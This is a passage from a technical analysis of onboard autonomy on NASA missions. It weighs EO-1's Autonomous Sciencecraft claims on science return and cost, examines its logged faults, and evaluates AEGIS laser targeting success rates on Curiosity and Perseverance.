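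EO-1's operators, however, could take only one or two images per orbit, regardless of how much data the radio link could carry, so sending a hundredth of the data didn't let them photograph a hundred times as many places. The same limit affects JPL's claim that deleting cloudy images would by itself double the number of usable ones. If half of all scenes are cloudy, a satellite that can send ten images has to take about twenty to send ten clear ones. It can do that if the radio link limits the mission, but not if it can take only ten images.

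JPL also estimated the dollar value of the claimed increase. Customers paid about $1,000 per image, and EO-1 took about eight paid images a day, which came to $2.4 million a year. JPL assumed a tenfold gain, which it called conservative, and counted the extra $21.6 million a year as a benefit of ASE. Together with lower operating costs, the benefit over five years came to $113 million. But customers were paying for complete images, and the calculation values each shorter summary at the same price. It also leaves out the cost of developing ASE.

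To support a claim about science return, the team would have needed to compare ASE's detectors with a schedule drawn up by people, with the same amount of data sent to Earth in each case. Scientists could then have counted the confirmed eruptions, thaws and floods in each set of data and checked whether the data were good enough to use. They would also have needed the full images of scenes that ASE rejected, to count the events it missed. EO-1 was close enough to Earth to send those images, so it was better suited to this comparison than any planetary mission.

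### What saved the money

The savings in operating costs have much better support. JPL reports that the yearly cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and it credits ASE with about $1 million of that. Sherwood and colleagues show where this part of the saving came from:

| Yearly cost | Before ASE | With ASE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
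| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

EO-1's operations team estimated these costs job by job, using its actual spending from earlier years where it could. The satellite then ran within the new budget from October 2005 to February 2006. The project reported these figures itself, but costs are easier to judge accurately than gains in science.

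Both rows reflect automated planning, not event detection. ASPEN, a ground-based version of the planner, took over much of the work. People still ranked the requests, but ASPEN picked the images that would fit and scheduled the transmissions and the satellite's turns. On board, CASPER and SCL turned a short list of goals into detailed commands, so operators no longer had to prepare and upload those commands every day and could cut weekend shifts. EO-1 would probably have saved nearly as much with the same planning software and no detectors.

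The automation also let the team produce new schedules within hours when equipment failed at the ground stations in Svalbard and Alaska, which normally handled more than half of EO-1's contacts. JPL's 2019 poster also reports that a better model of Hyperion's temperature in ASPEN let the satellite take a third more images. If that meant going from 75 to 100 images a week, the 25 extra images from one week would outnumber the positive triggers from an average year.

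The cost estimate also weakens the case for detecting events on board. For a fair comparison, the operations team estimated the cost of running EO-1 without ASE but with the ability to switch to an urgent target within 24 hours. The team evidently thought that people on the ground could do this with enough paid staff. Near the equator, EO-1 passed about every three days, so a one-day delay would often have made no difference to the next image.

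### Alerts from other satellites and the ground

Far more of EO-1's images came from events that other instruments had detected. The team linked the satellite to a network that it called a sensorweb, and JPL's final totals list 5,971 images from it, or 9% of the total. That is 23 times the number of positive triggers on board. The papers describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Another satellite surveys a wide area in coarse detail, or a sensor on the ground takes a reading. The MODIS cameras on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, for example, have pixels 250 metres to 1 kilometre wide.
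2. A monitoring service's software finds a likely fire, flood or eruption and publishes an alert.
3. The network compares the alert with rules that scientists have set for that place.
4. If a rule matches, ASPEN tries to fit an EO-1 image into the schedule according to its priority.
5. The request goes up to EO-1, and ASE takes the image unless it clashes with something already in the onboard plan.

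Scientists can adapt the rules to how each volcano normally behaves. Kilauea is active so often that a volcanologist might require several monitoring systems to report activity with high confidence. At Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, a single doubtful alert might be enough.

One system that used weather satellites sent volcano alerts within an hour of the observation, while the data for fire alerts took three to six hours to arrive. Ground instruments at Kilauea measured gas, earthquakes and the tilt of the slopes, so the network could in principle order an image before an eruption began. In Wisconsin, temperature readings from a lake research station could prompt an image when a lake was about to freeze.

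The flood network used QuikSCAT, a radar satellite that could detect surface water through cloud, and so avoided the worst weakness of ASE's own flood detector. The software averaged seven days of readings so that a short rainstorm over a city wouldn't count as a flood, then compared the average with readings from the same season a year earlier to exclude ordinary wetlands. Hyperion still needed a gap in the clouds to photograph any flood the radar found.

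The volcano network also has a published success rate, which ASE's detectors lack. According to the 2019 poster, more than 35% of the images prompted by volcano alerts showed active heat, while continuous monitoring by MODIS found heat at less than a hundredth of that rate. This comparison is too easy, because a camera that is always on mostly records quiet ground. Regular visits to the volcanoes that experts thought most active would have been a more demanding comparison. The images without active heat weren't necessarily all mistakes, since cloud could have hidden the lava or the eruption could have stopped before EO-1 arrived.

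SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* reports on images of an eruption in its early stages. Davies, whom the article quotes, credits the Volcano Sensor Web, but the article refers readers to ASE for more information, so it is easy to credit ASE with the network's work. Both ASE and the network used software to make decisions, following rules that people had written in advance. When an alert came from outside the spacecraft, though, the software made the decision on the ground, where computers were faster and people could keep every alert and inspect it later. ASE then fit in the request it received, much as it did with a request from a scientist.

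The ground software, ASPEN, could also use cloud forecasts to choose targets. In two tests in February 2004, it used forecasts from a weather satellite to choose which of several Minnesota lakes EO-1 would photograph. ASE's cloud detector could reject an image only after EO-1 had taken it. Later missions have tried to remove this limit by having satellites look ahead along their path.

The advantage of an onboard detector over the network was that it could use EO-1's own detailed image immediately, without a radio contact. This was seldom decisive around the Earth, where other satellites passed over the same volcano several times a day. The team hoped to use the software next at Jupiter's moon Io, where no other satellites would be available to send an alert.

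## Fault reports from EO-1

JPL counted about 25 faults in roughly 22 months of flight, up to July 2005, and four of them caused the loss of images. An appendix to its validation report describes 14 faults in detail, usually with the cause and the fix. These entries show how ASE behaved in situations its developers hadn't planned for, which the successful tests mostly couldn't show.

The team sorted the faults into four types:

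| Type | Meaning | Among the 14 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Ordinary programming errors | 6 | A detector's summary overwrote part of CASPER's memory |
| Modelling | Errors in CASPER's or SCL's model of the satellite | 5 | SCL required a radio voltage that was valid only once the radio was on |
| Operator | Mistakes in what people sent to the satellite | 3 | Two images in a row had the same file number |
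| Hardware | Broken equipment | 0 | None |

JPL calls modelling faults the most common type, but its detailed list contains more software faults. About 11 faults are missing from that list, and including them could reverse the order. The labels are also imprecise. JPL classes the faults of 21 February and 19 June 2005 as modelling faults, yet engineers fixed both by patching the scheduling algorithm. Counting those two as software faults would bring the list to eight software faults and three modelling faults.

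Four faults led to lost images, but JPL doesn't say which ones. The appendix describes one image interrupted in November 2003, two lost in December 2004 and 11 lost in February 2005, for a total of 14. ASE had taken more than 2,700 images by August 2005. In June 2005 CASPER removed more images from its schedule, but JPL doesn't say how many.

### Wrong assumptions about the satellite

The team blames the modelling faults mainly on its simulators, which modelled some of EO-1's behaviour incorrectly. A clear example is a fault in July 2004, which JPL dates to the 14th and *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) dates to the 15th.

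ASE was due to send its images to Earth, but the transmission didn't start. SCL had a rule that the radio's voltage and current must be at the right level before it switched the radio on, but on the satellite those readings were valid only when the radio was already on. The testbed's simulated radio always returned the "on" values, so the error didn't show up in ground tests. Operators saw SCL's warnings, noticed that no images were arriving and started the transmission by hand. The team then deleted the rule.

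Another of SCL's rules worked well that day. The rule stopped SCL from clearing the recorder because SCL had no record of a successful transmission. Without it, a failed transmission could have led to the loss of every image on board.

Faults were generally more frequent after a new software release. Chien and colleagues explain in their *Lessons Learned* paper that full testing of later versions took months and achieved little, so the team tested mainly the parts it had changed. They mention a new release in January 2005, and the published accounts describe four faults between 31 January and 26 February. But ASE had also just started running the satellite full time, so it had more opportunities to fail.

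### 1 April 2004: a false report of failure

During the acceptance tests, EO-1 photographed sea ice at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. ASE was supposed to copy the image into working memory, run the ice detector immediately and run the cloud detector an hour later. If the result passed the scientists' threshold, ASE would order another image.

The copying worked, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping code made SCL's check on it time out. SCL therefore recorded the step as a failure. Both CASPER and SCL had a rule that no detector could run until the copying had succeeded, and they applied it differently:

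- **The ice detector.** CASPER found the conflict too late. It had already locked this activity into the plan and sent it to SCL, which checked the rule again and blocked the command.
- **The cloud detector.** This run was still an hour away, so CASPER had time to remove it from the plan.

Operators learned of the problem at the next radio contact, when they saw SCL's warnings and found that ASE hadn't analysed the image. Engineers traced the false report using log files and replayed telemetry. Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL could have checked several records instead of one before treating the copying as a failure. They don't say whether the team made that change.

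This case shows that SCL could stop a command that CASPER was too slow to withdraw, and JPL presents it as proof that the layers kept ASE safe. But the image was in memory, so the detectors could have run without harm. Both layers applied the rule correctly, but they relied on the same false record, so the second couldn't correct the first and ASE lost its chance to choose a follow-up.

### 31 January 2005: a cancelled radio contact

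On 31 January 2005, ASE didn't start one of its scheduled radio contacts. Telemetry showed that CASPER had dropped the contact from the plan after operators made an unscheduled one several hours earlier. The operators had bypassed CASPER and switched on the satellite's transceiver themselves.

CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go from off to on or from on to off, but not from on to on. When CASPER registered that the transceiver was on, it carried that state forward to the next contact, which was due to begin by switching the transceiver on. That would have broken the rule, so CASPER deleted the contact. The conflict disappeared when the operators finished and switched the transceiver off, but CASPER didn't restore the contact because adding an activity close to its start time was risky.

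CASPER followed its rules throughout, including the one against late additions. The problem was the model, which did not account for people operating the transceiver. The team removed the rule about switching after deciding that doing so posed no risk to the satellite. Tran and colleagues also describe a more general solution, in which CASPER would wait to resolve a conflict until it had to. In this case the conflict would have gone away on its own. The developers had started work on this solution but considered it too experimental to fly.

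The same problem could arise without an operator. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an instrument due to start at 10:00. SCL has to send the command slightly early to allow for delays. If the instrument then starts before 10:00, CASPER counts its power twice, once as current use and once in the forecast. In the worst case, CASPER deletes later activities to fix a forecast shortage that would have disappeared by 10:00.

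Losing a radio contact can matter more than losing an image, because operators use contacts to find out what ASE has done and to change its instructions. EO-1 had several contacts a day, so losing this one mattered little. On a deep-space mission with one contact a week, the same error could leave operators unable to do either for two weeks.

Other actions on the ground caused problems. On 7 April 2004, a routine command to clear some counters restarted the recorder's processor and disabled ASE for several days. On 15 November 2004, operators accidentally loaded random data in place of the day's goals, but CASPER discarded it and returned to its existing plan. On 2 May 2005, new ground software deleted a file of goals while CASPER was reading it. CASPER stopped working, and ASE failed to start two contacts before operators intervened.

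### 21 February 2005: eleven lost images

This fault began with two images that overlapped in the schedule. While trying to separate them, CASPER put the satellite into an abnormal state that ASE couldn't correct automatically. That state conflicted with the images that came next, so CASPER kept deleting them. JPL doesn't say what the state was.

Operators noticed during radio contacts that expected images weren't arriving. They couldn't tell why, so they stopped ASE to investigate. EO-1 had lost 11 images, a little less than a day's worth at the usual rate of about 100 a week. Engineers replayed CASPER's telemetry, traced the problem to the overlap and patched the scheduling algorithm.

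JPL reports no damage to the satellite, and people could switch the software off. But nothing on board limited how many images CASPER could delete. Deleting one image is an ordinary way to repair a plan, and CASPER had no rule for treating a long run of deletions as a sign of trouble.

The team considered adding a program that would detect when EO-1 had been in an abnormal state for a long time and ask CASPER to return it to normal. They decided against it because it would have required large changes to the system. People therefore had to spot the problem themselves, but staff were in the control centre for only 12 hours a day, according to Tran and colleagues' 2004 paper on CASPER. Operators could see live telemetry during a contact, but recorded telemetry took about 24 hours to reach them.

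### 19 June 2005: an open cover

Four months later, two more images overlapped. This time CASPER sent a command to open the instruments' covers without the matching command to close them. The open covers conflicted with later images, and CASPER again started deleting those images.

However, it didn't delete those images' command to turn the satellite back towards Earth, and the command went to SCL. SCL's rules didn't allow a turn with the covers open, so when its script found them open, it closed them and then turned the satellite. EO-1 was now in a normal state, and CASPER could schedule images again.

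Of the four cases, this is the best evidence for having separate layers. CASPER had left the covers open, and SCL corrected the mistake by checking their actual position, whereas in April 2004 SCL had acted on a false record. But the recovery was partly luck. If CASPER had deleted the turn along with the images, SCL would have had no reason to close the covers then, and the deletions might have continued as they had in February.

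JPL doesn't say who noticed the fault or what data revealed it. Engineers patched the scheduling algorithm again. They had meant the February patch to prevent this kind of problem, so either it was incomplete or the second overlap exposed a different error.

### The cost of a cautious rule

All four faults came from how ASE represented and managed the satellite, not from a poor choice of scientific criteria. SCL had recorded a finished step as a failure, operators had switched on a transceiver, and CASPER couldn't cleanly separate overlapping images. CASPER and SCL then applied their rules, often by cancelling something. Cancelling is a sensible way to protect hardware, because an instrument can't overheat while taking an image that has been cancelled, but it doesn't protect the images.

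On 26 February 2005, EO-1 was photographing an area in Peru when SCL ordered the cover of the spacecraft's second camera, the Advanced Land Imager, to close. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL didn't register the change and sent the command again. Repeating the command did no harm because the cover was already shut, but deleting a radio contact in response to a false alarm is much harder to undo.

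According to Chien and colleagues in *Lessons Learned*, engineers could deal with a fault by changing how people operated the satellite, patching the software in orbit, or waiting for the next release. A patch could introduce new errors, and a release took three weeks to upload and days to check. It was often easier to change a procedure on the ground or remove a rule that caused false alarms, although removing a rule left ASE with one fewer check.

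SCL also lacked checks for some time-critical commands because data on the satellite's state reached it too slowly. According to Tran and colleagues' 2004 paper, each part of the satellite reported its state only every 1 to 8 seconds, while a typical image took 8 seconds. JPL accepts that SCL could no longer ensure that these commands were safe. CASPER's planning and the flight software's own protection remained. JPL doesn't list the commands affected or link any fault to the missing checks.

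Slow data could also make a check fail even when it was still in place. In August 2004, engineers found that SCL had sent the recorder a stop command a couple of seconds before the instruments finished a calibration. SCL had a rule against this, but the two commands were so close together that SCL's information about the instruments was out of date. The team fixed the problem by having CASPER schedule the recorder's command later.

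### Faults that the list could miss

The appendix is good evidence that the faults it lists happened, because the developers wanted other missions to adopt ASE and had little reason to invent faults, especially embarrassing ones. It is much weaker evidence that there were no others. It covers just over half of the 25 or so known cases, omits the one in Peru, and stops in July 2005, although ASE ran until 2017.

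The absence of hardware faults is weak evidence too, because the team chose not to focus on detecting them. Livingstone 2, a diagnostic program from NASA's Ames Research Center, flew with ASE from autumn 2004, but Tran and colleagues report that it wasn't operating during any of the faults in their paper. It also monitored the satellite rather than CASPER or SCL, so it couldn't have detected a fault in the planner.

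The list of causes and fixes also doesn't show how much uncertainty the team was willing to accept. Chien and colleagues' *Lessons Learned* gives a fuller account of the fault in November 2003, when the recorder lost power during imaging. ASE had kept the processor so busy that it blocked a routine memory check for more than 8 seconds, and this delay triggered an automatic shutdown. Engineers discovered the shutdown rule only by reading the code, because their documentation didn't mention it.

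The team found the cause after two and a half weeks. They had already agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even without an explanation, despite a real chance that the fault would happen again. When CASPER crashed in early 2005, the operations team suggested restarting after two weeks, again even without an explanation. According to Sherwood and colleagues, such risks were tolerable partly because ASE didn't run on the main flight computer, so a failure would generally result in lost images, not loss of control of the satellite.

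The biggest gap in the fault list is scientific mistakes. JPL's four types of fault have no obvious place for a detector that misses an eruption or misclassifies snow as cloud. ASE would carry on as designed after such an error, with no warning. Where the sources say how people discovered a fault, they usually noticed a warning, a crash, missing data or a missed contact. Readers therefore can't tell from the list how often ASE made a poor scientific choice. Wrong targets are easier to find on Mars, because AEGIS's measurements come back with close-up pictures of what the laser hit.

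## Flight results from the Mars rovers

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance, according to JPL. Its developers reported that over 93% of its targets on Curiosity in the first year were the kind of rock the science team wanted. They expected blind targeting to hit that kind of rock about 24% of the time.

That gap is large enough to justify using AEGIS after a drive instead of firing the laser in a preset direction. These rates compare AEGIS only with blind pointing, so they don't show how it would compare with a geologist.

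### Sixteen years of targets

Opportunity's results are the least documented of the three rovers'. Estlin and colleagues report that engineers uploaded AEGIS to it in December 2009. Francis and Estlin say the targets AEGIS found for the panoramic camera included outcrop, cobbles, boulders and rocks thrown out of craters, but they don't report the number of runs or mistakes.

The other two rovers have running totals:

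| Rover | Date | Targets so far |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | March 2018 | over 130 |
| Curiosity | 11 May 2026 | 596 |
| Perseverance | 25 September 2024 | 170 |
| Perseverance | 11 May 2026 | 293 |

On Curiosity, AEGIS chose about 70 targets a year in its first 22 months and has averaged under 60 a year since. On Perseverance, the average has stayed close to 75 a year. JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) reports that Curiosity's team used AEGIS on almost every drive when there was enough power, so fewer drives or less spare power could explain the decline on Curiosity.

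The totals mainly measure demand for AEGIS. Scientists decide in each plan whether to include it, and they would probably not have kept using it for ten years if the results weren't useful. But a measurement could also be useful when the laser hit something other than the rock they had hoped for.

Francis and Estlin write that Curiosity would not have observed any of its first 130 or so AEGIS targets without the software. This is probably true of those particular rocks, but the team had already been using blind targeting after drives, so some AEGIS measurements replaced blind ones.

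### What the 93% counts

Curiosity's science team used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, according to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. In two of those uses, AEGIS corrected an aim that people had chosen, and in nearly all the others it picked the target itself.

Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving in that period, all of it over new ground, AEGIS selected "the most desired target material" more than 93% of the time, and every observation returned usable chemical data. The developers' 2017 paper reports these results, and Yirka (2017) reprints its abstract in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*.

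The team wanted AEGIS to target outcrop, which geologists value because it is still in its original place and so records how the area formed. AEGIS can't test for outcrop directly, so the team chose settings that should favour it, such as the preference for bright rock on sol 1400.

The developers counted outcrop as a success, so the 93% measures both whether AEGIS applied its settings correctly and whether those settings suited the terrain. If they had counted every bright patch, AEGIS could hardly have failed, because it was ranking patches by brightness. The people who chose the settings therefore deserve part of the credit.

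JPL and Yirka don't say who decided which targets were outcrop. Some cases must have been debatable, such as a slab that had cracked and shifted slightly. A few disputed slabs would change the 93% by a few points but couldn't bring it close to 24%.

### Where the 24% comes from

Raymond Francis, who led the engineering work to install AEGIS on Curiosity, said in JPL's 2017 account that with blind targeting, "half the time it would just hit soil." Many of the other shots would have hit loose rock, so it is plausible that about 24% would have hit outcrop.

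The 24% is an expected rate, not the result of a trial in which the rover alternated between AEGIS and blind pointing. JPL and Yirka give the number without the calculation, but one simple way to estimate such a rate is from the share of the ground that outcrop covers, since a laser pointed blindly should hit outcrop about that often.

An invented example shows why software can beat this rate so easily. Suppose a rover stops at five places, where outcrop covers 60%, 30%, 20%, 10% and none of the ground within the laser's range. The average success rate for blind pointing would be:

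(60 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 0) / 5 = 24%

Software that found outcrop wherever there was any would succeed at four of the five stops, or 80%, because the outcrop could be anywhere in the image. Blind pointing succeeds only if there is outcrop exactly where the instrument is aimed. A large part of AEGIS's advantage therefore comes from looking at the scene before aiming, even without fine judgement about which rock is best.

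The rate also depends heavily on the terrain. Curiosity must have had outcrop in view at nearly every stop to reach 93%. With the same settings, AEGIS would do worse on a plain of sand, and blind pointing would do almost as well as AEGIS on solid bedrock.

Chance can't explain the gap, even though the number of runs was small. As a rough check, if each of the 52 uses that weren't corrections measured one target, and 49 of those targets were outcrop, the success rate would be 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. Blind pointing would have hit outcrop in 12 or 13 of the 52.

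Pointing refinement, the mode that corrects aim set by humans, has no comparable statistics. Francis and Estlin reported in March 2018 that it had improved the aim in every run, and that in some cases ChemCam would otherwise have missed the target. They don't say how many runs they counted, but there were only two in the first year, so there can't have been many.

### Four years on Curiosity

JPL also gives success rates for sols 1343 to 2830, roughly the first four years of routine use:

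| Period | What counts as a success | AEGIS | Blind pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Preferred material | over 93% | about 24% |
| First four years | Preferred material | over 86% | under 20% |
| First four years | Outcrop or other rock | over 90% | under 40% |

The four years include the first one, so the rate in the later years was probably a little below 86%. The expected rate for blind pointing also fell, which suggests that the rover had reached ground with less of the preferred material. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since 86% is within the rough interval for the first year. AEGIS's rate was still more than four times the estimate for blind pointing.

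The last row makes it possible to separate finding a rock from finding the right kind of rock. Assume that every preferred target also counted as outcrop or rock, and treat JPL's limits as exact values. The preferred share of the rocks that each method hit would then be:

Blind pointing: 20 / 40 = 50%

AEGIS: 86 / 90 = 96%

AEGIS kept the laser off the soil and also chose better among rocks. The rocks it hit were nearly always the kind the team wanted, compared with about half of those hit by blind pointing.

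The team's filters and ranking probably explain much of this difference, but we can't prove that from these numbers. Outcrop might also produce more or larger outlines than loose rock, in which case even a random choice among the outlines would often select outcrop. The developers could measure the effect of ranking by comparing AEGIS's choice in each picture with a random choice from the same candidates.

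### How much faster ChemCam worked

ChemCam fired its laser more often after AEGIS arrived, though the sources differ on the size of the increase. JPL gives a 25% rise but cites an increase from 255 to 311 shots per sol. Yirka gives a rise from 256 to 327, as do Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*. The two sets of numbers give:

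(311 − 255) / 255 = 22%

(327 − 256) / 256 = 28%

Neither is 25%, although JPL may have rounded or used a different period. The starting values are almost the same, so the sources differ on the pace after AEGIS arrived. The higher value comes from the 2017 paper, which covered only the first year. JPL credits the lower one to a 2023 paper, which could have averaged over a longer period. That would fit with AEGIS choosing targets less often after 2018.

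The sources also use different units. Yirka gives the rate in "targeting" per day, Wronkiewicz and colleagues in "collections" per sol, and JPL in laser shots. The first two can't mean whole targets, because ChemCam doesn't measure hundreds of rocks a day, so laser shots are much more plausible. SuperCam typically fires about 300 shots at one target, according to Francis and colleagues. If ChemCam is similar, 256 shots per sol is a little less than one target per sol.

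AEGIS's own measurements were numerous enough to account for most of the rise. It chose over 130 targets in the roughly 650 sols to March 2018. At 300 shots each, that comes to:

130 × 300 / 650 = 60 shots per sol

The increase is 56 shots per sol by JPL's numbers and 71 by the others. The estimate is rough because the number of shots varies with the size of the raster. It also doesn't subtract the blind measurements that AEGIS replaced. Other changes, such as how much time the rover spent driving or drilling, could also have affected this before-and-after comparison.

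When Curiosity's managers applied for funding to extend the mission, they cited AEGIS as a reason for its higher productivity. Applicants have reason to emphasise such gains, so the shot counts are better evidence for the claim.

A second measurement of the same kind of slab adds less knowledge than the first measurement of a new kind. But Francis and Estlin point out that some studies depend on many closely spaced measurements along the route, and for those the extra shots are valuable even when each target is ordinary.

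### From Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel

Perseverance depends on AEGIS most when it is driving hard. The clearest example is a 2.44-kilometre journey between two sites called Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel, from sol 1092 to sol 1175. Francis and colleagues counted how the team used the laser on the way:

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Plans sent to the rover | 48 |
| Plans that used AEGIS | 45 |
| Plans in which AEGIS chose at least half of the targets | 35 |
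| Plans in which AEGIS chose every target | 12 |
| Targets chosen by people | 56 |
| Targets chosen by AEGIS | 56 |

Driving often dominates Perseverance's plans, and the team sometimes has to cut back the measurements it would normally make before setting off. AEGIS makes up for some of that loss by choosing targets after the drive. Over the whole journey, SuperCam measured an average of one target for every 22 metres of driving, compared with one for every 44 metres if only the targets that people chose are counted.

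This doesn't quite mean that AEGIS doubled the amount of science, because without it the team might have used blind pointing, given the time and power to another instrument, or fitted in more targets before the drives.

The even split between people and software also applies only to this period of fast driving, which was far from typical of the mission. By 25 September 2024, AEGIS had chosen 170 targets on Perseverance. A third of them came from these 83 sols, which made up about a tenth of the time since the team began using the software. During the rest of that time, AEGIS chose a target roughly once every six or seven sols.

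People influenced the choice of targets during this journey less than the even split suggests. In the 12 plans where AEGIS chose all the targets, the team's scientific preferences affected the choice only through the direction of the source image and the AEGIS settings, which the team often leaves unchanged.

Francis and colleagues write that AEGIS has performed well at picking desirable targets on Perseverance, but they give no success rate. Curiosity's 93% can't be assumed to apply, because Perseverance is exploring different terrain with different cameras. Francis and colleagues' account of the misses is more useful, since it shows which conditions cause them.

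### Pale soil

Perseverance's default profile favours light-toned outcrop, because rock in place is usually paler than the soil around it. If there is no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock, a sensible second choice. But if the only rocks are a few small, dark or shaded ones, it sometimes picks the pale soil between them.

AEGIS can pick soil as a target only if Rockster first draws an outline around it. Francis and colleagues noticed that AEGIS seems to pick soil more often where the soil looks rough, perhaps because rough ground has more edges that Rockster can join into a closed outline.

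The soil then has to outscore the rocks, which is likely if the profile rewards brightness. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a patch of soil might have a brightness of 0.6 and a dark stone 0.3. If the stone is also small, its size won't make up the difference. AEGIS has followed its instructions correctly, but they use brightness as a sign of outcrop, and soil is the brightest material in this scene.

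The team could set AEGIS to prefer dark targets instead, but the team would need to know before the drive that the rover would stop on ground without outcrop. If there was outcrop after all, AEGIS could aim the laser at loose, dark rocks beside the outcrop.

AEGIS picks soil in a small minority of its runs on Perseverance, and those measurements are still useful. The laser returns the soil's chemistry, and the SuperCam team sometimes measures soil on purpose. Francis likewise said that the blind shots that hit soil on Curiosity weren't wasted. But when AEGIS picks soil, it uses time that the team had hoped to spend learning about the bedrock.

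### Runs without a target

In a few runs on Perseverance, the filters have removed every candidate and AEGIS has chosen nothing. This can happen when, for example, all the rocks are too small for the raster or too far away for the laser.

AEGIS is also doing what the team asked when it finds no target that passes the filters. Looser filters would produce fewer of these empty runs, but some of the extra measurements would be poor. If the team allowed smaller rocks, for example, some of the laser points would land on the soil beside them. An empty run wastes some of the rover's time, but it doesn't add misleading data.

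Empty runs matter when reading a success rate, because a rate that counts only the chosen targets leaves them out. Suppose AEGIS runs 50 times, finds no suitable target in five of those runs, and picks outcrop in 42 of the other 45:

42 / 45 = 93% of chosen targets

42 / 50 = 84% of all runs

A team could raise the first number by making the filters stricter, even if the rover then made fewer useful measurements. JPL and Yirka don't say whether Curiosity's rates include empty runs. The lower number in this example would still be far above the 24% for blind pointing, and it would give a better idea of what a scientist can expect from adding AEGIS to a plan.

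### A picture spoiled by the Sun

More unusually, one run on Perseverance was empty because the Sun was in the source image. The rover had been choosing its own path and stopped on a slope, which tilted the west-facing camera upwards. Rockster found very few targets in the glare, and AEGIS rejected them all because the stereo images gave poor estimates of their distance.

A different ranking could not have improved this run, because the problem was in the image. The distance filter probably prevented a worse result, since a bad distance estimate could have left SuperCam out of focus.

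Self-driving makes this kind of problem harder to avoid, because when a rover picks its own path, the team can't be sure which way it will face or how it will be tilted when it stops. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) that navigation software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year.

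The team responded by aiming later source images so that they would usually face away from the west, even after a self-guided drive. This changed where AEGIS looked but not which targets it preferred. The fault was easy to spot because AEGIS returned no target. But if AEGIS picks a dull rock and misses a much better one nearby, the run looks like a success unless someone studies the source image afterwards.

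### The same picture and the same few minutes

A geologist might well have picked a better rock than AEGIS did, but the published success rates don't measure this, because any piece of outcrop counts as a hit even if a more interesting one lay beside it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, make a similar point in their review, treating the 93% as a measure of how often AEGIS delivered the material people had requested rather than of its ability to make discoveries. Some AEGIS targets have led to important findings, but the success rate doesn't take those findings into account.

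Geologists also have reasons to choose differently from AEGIS. AEGIS scores each outline separately, while a geologist can look at how the rocks relate to one another and might choose a spot because two layers meet there. A geologist can also remember what the rover measured last week and decide that another pale slab isn't worth the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between AEGIS and human geologists has to give the geologists the same imagery and decision time that the software had. A full AEGIS run takes 150 to 450 seconds on Curiosity's processor, so the geologists would have two and a half to seven and a half minutes. Comparing AEGIS's targets with those the science team chose at the same stop the next day would be unfair, because by then the team would have more pictures, far more time to discuss them, and sometimes the results from AEGIS's own target.

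Such a test could use source images from past runs. Geologists who hadn't seen the sites would get the same stereo pair, limits on distance and size, and instruction as AEGIS, such as "find light-toned outcrop", and would each choose a target. Other geologists would judge all the choices without knowing which came from the software. If the first group also hit outcrop about 93% of the time, AEGIS would be as good as they are at following that instruction in that terrain.

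In a second round, the researchers could drop the instruction and ask the geologists to choose the most informative target in the picture. If the geologists often chose something other than pale outcrop, the fault would lie more in what the profile leaves out than in how AEGIS follows it. Two geologists might also disagree, so the researchers would need to measure that disagreement before blaming the software for differing from either of them.

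No geologist is available in the hours after a drive, so the team's real alternatives to AEGIS are to point blindly, use the time for something else, or wait for the next plan. Blind pointing is therefore a good baseline for deciding whether to run AEGIS on a particular afternoon. *Space AI* (2025) describes the software as a limited extension of the science plan for times when Earth can't take part, not as a replacement for geologists.

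Comparing AEGIS's targets with those people choose becomes more important when a mission starts to plan around the software. If the team drives further each sol because it expects AEGIS to cover the laser measurements, AEGIS's targets partly replace ones that people would have chosen. The team would then need to know how much quality it loses when the software chooses, as well as how many measurements it gains.

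## Case reports: how scientists check and use what the software chose

In the success rates, any piece of outcrop counts as a hit, even if scientists learned nothing from it. Scientists judge individual rocks once the data reach Earth. They have used AEGIS's measurements to choose follow-up targets and, at least once, to leave a site without taking a sample. JPL also lists three AEGIS targets as notable discoveries.

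The team's settings probably made all three finds more likely, but AEGIS couldn't have selected these rocks for the chemistry that made them interesting, because it ranks rocks by their appearance before the laser fires. JPL picked these three examples from 889 targets on two rovers, so they show what scientists can do with a result but are poor evidence of how often a target leads to one.

### What comes back from a run

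People can see which rocks AEGIS considered as well as the one it picked. Yirka reprints some of Curiosity's source images from sols 1400 to 1660 with the candidates outlined. Blue outlines mark the candidates AEGIS rejected, and red outlines mark those it kept. Green shading marks the top-ranked target and orange the second. If a geologist spots a better rock in the picture, the outlines help explain why AEGIS passed it over. A red outline means the rock ranked too low, a blue outline means it failed a filter, and no outline means Rockster never found it. The team would adjust a different setting to fix each of these problems.

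The run also returns close-ups from the instrument's own camera. JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS for the First Time* shows one of the first two targets AEGIS chose on that rover, a rock about 5 metres away named AEGIS_0442B. In the name, 0442 is the sol and B distinguishes the rock from the other target. These names stay with the data, so scientists can still tell AEGIS's targets from their own years later.

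Images from a second camera sometimes confirm where the laser hit. The Planetary Society's *Curiosity sol 1951 post-drive AEGIS target* shows a dark red patch where the laser's plasma blew the dust off a rock. Near the centre of the patch is a three-by-three grid of small bright points.

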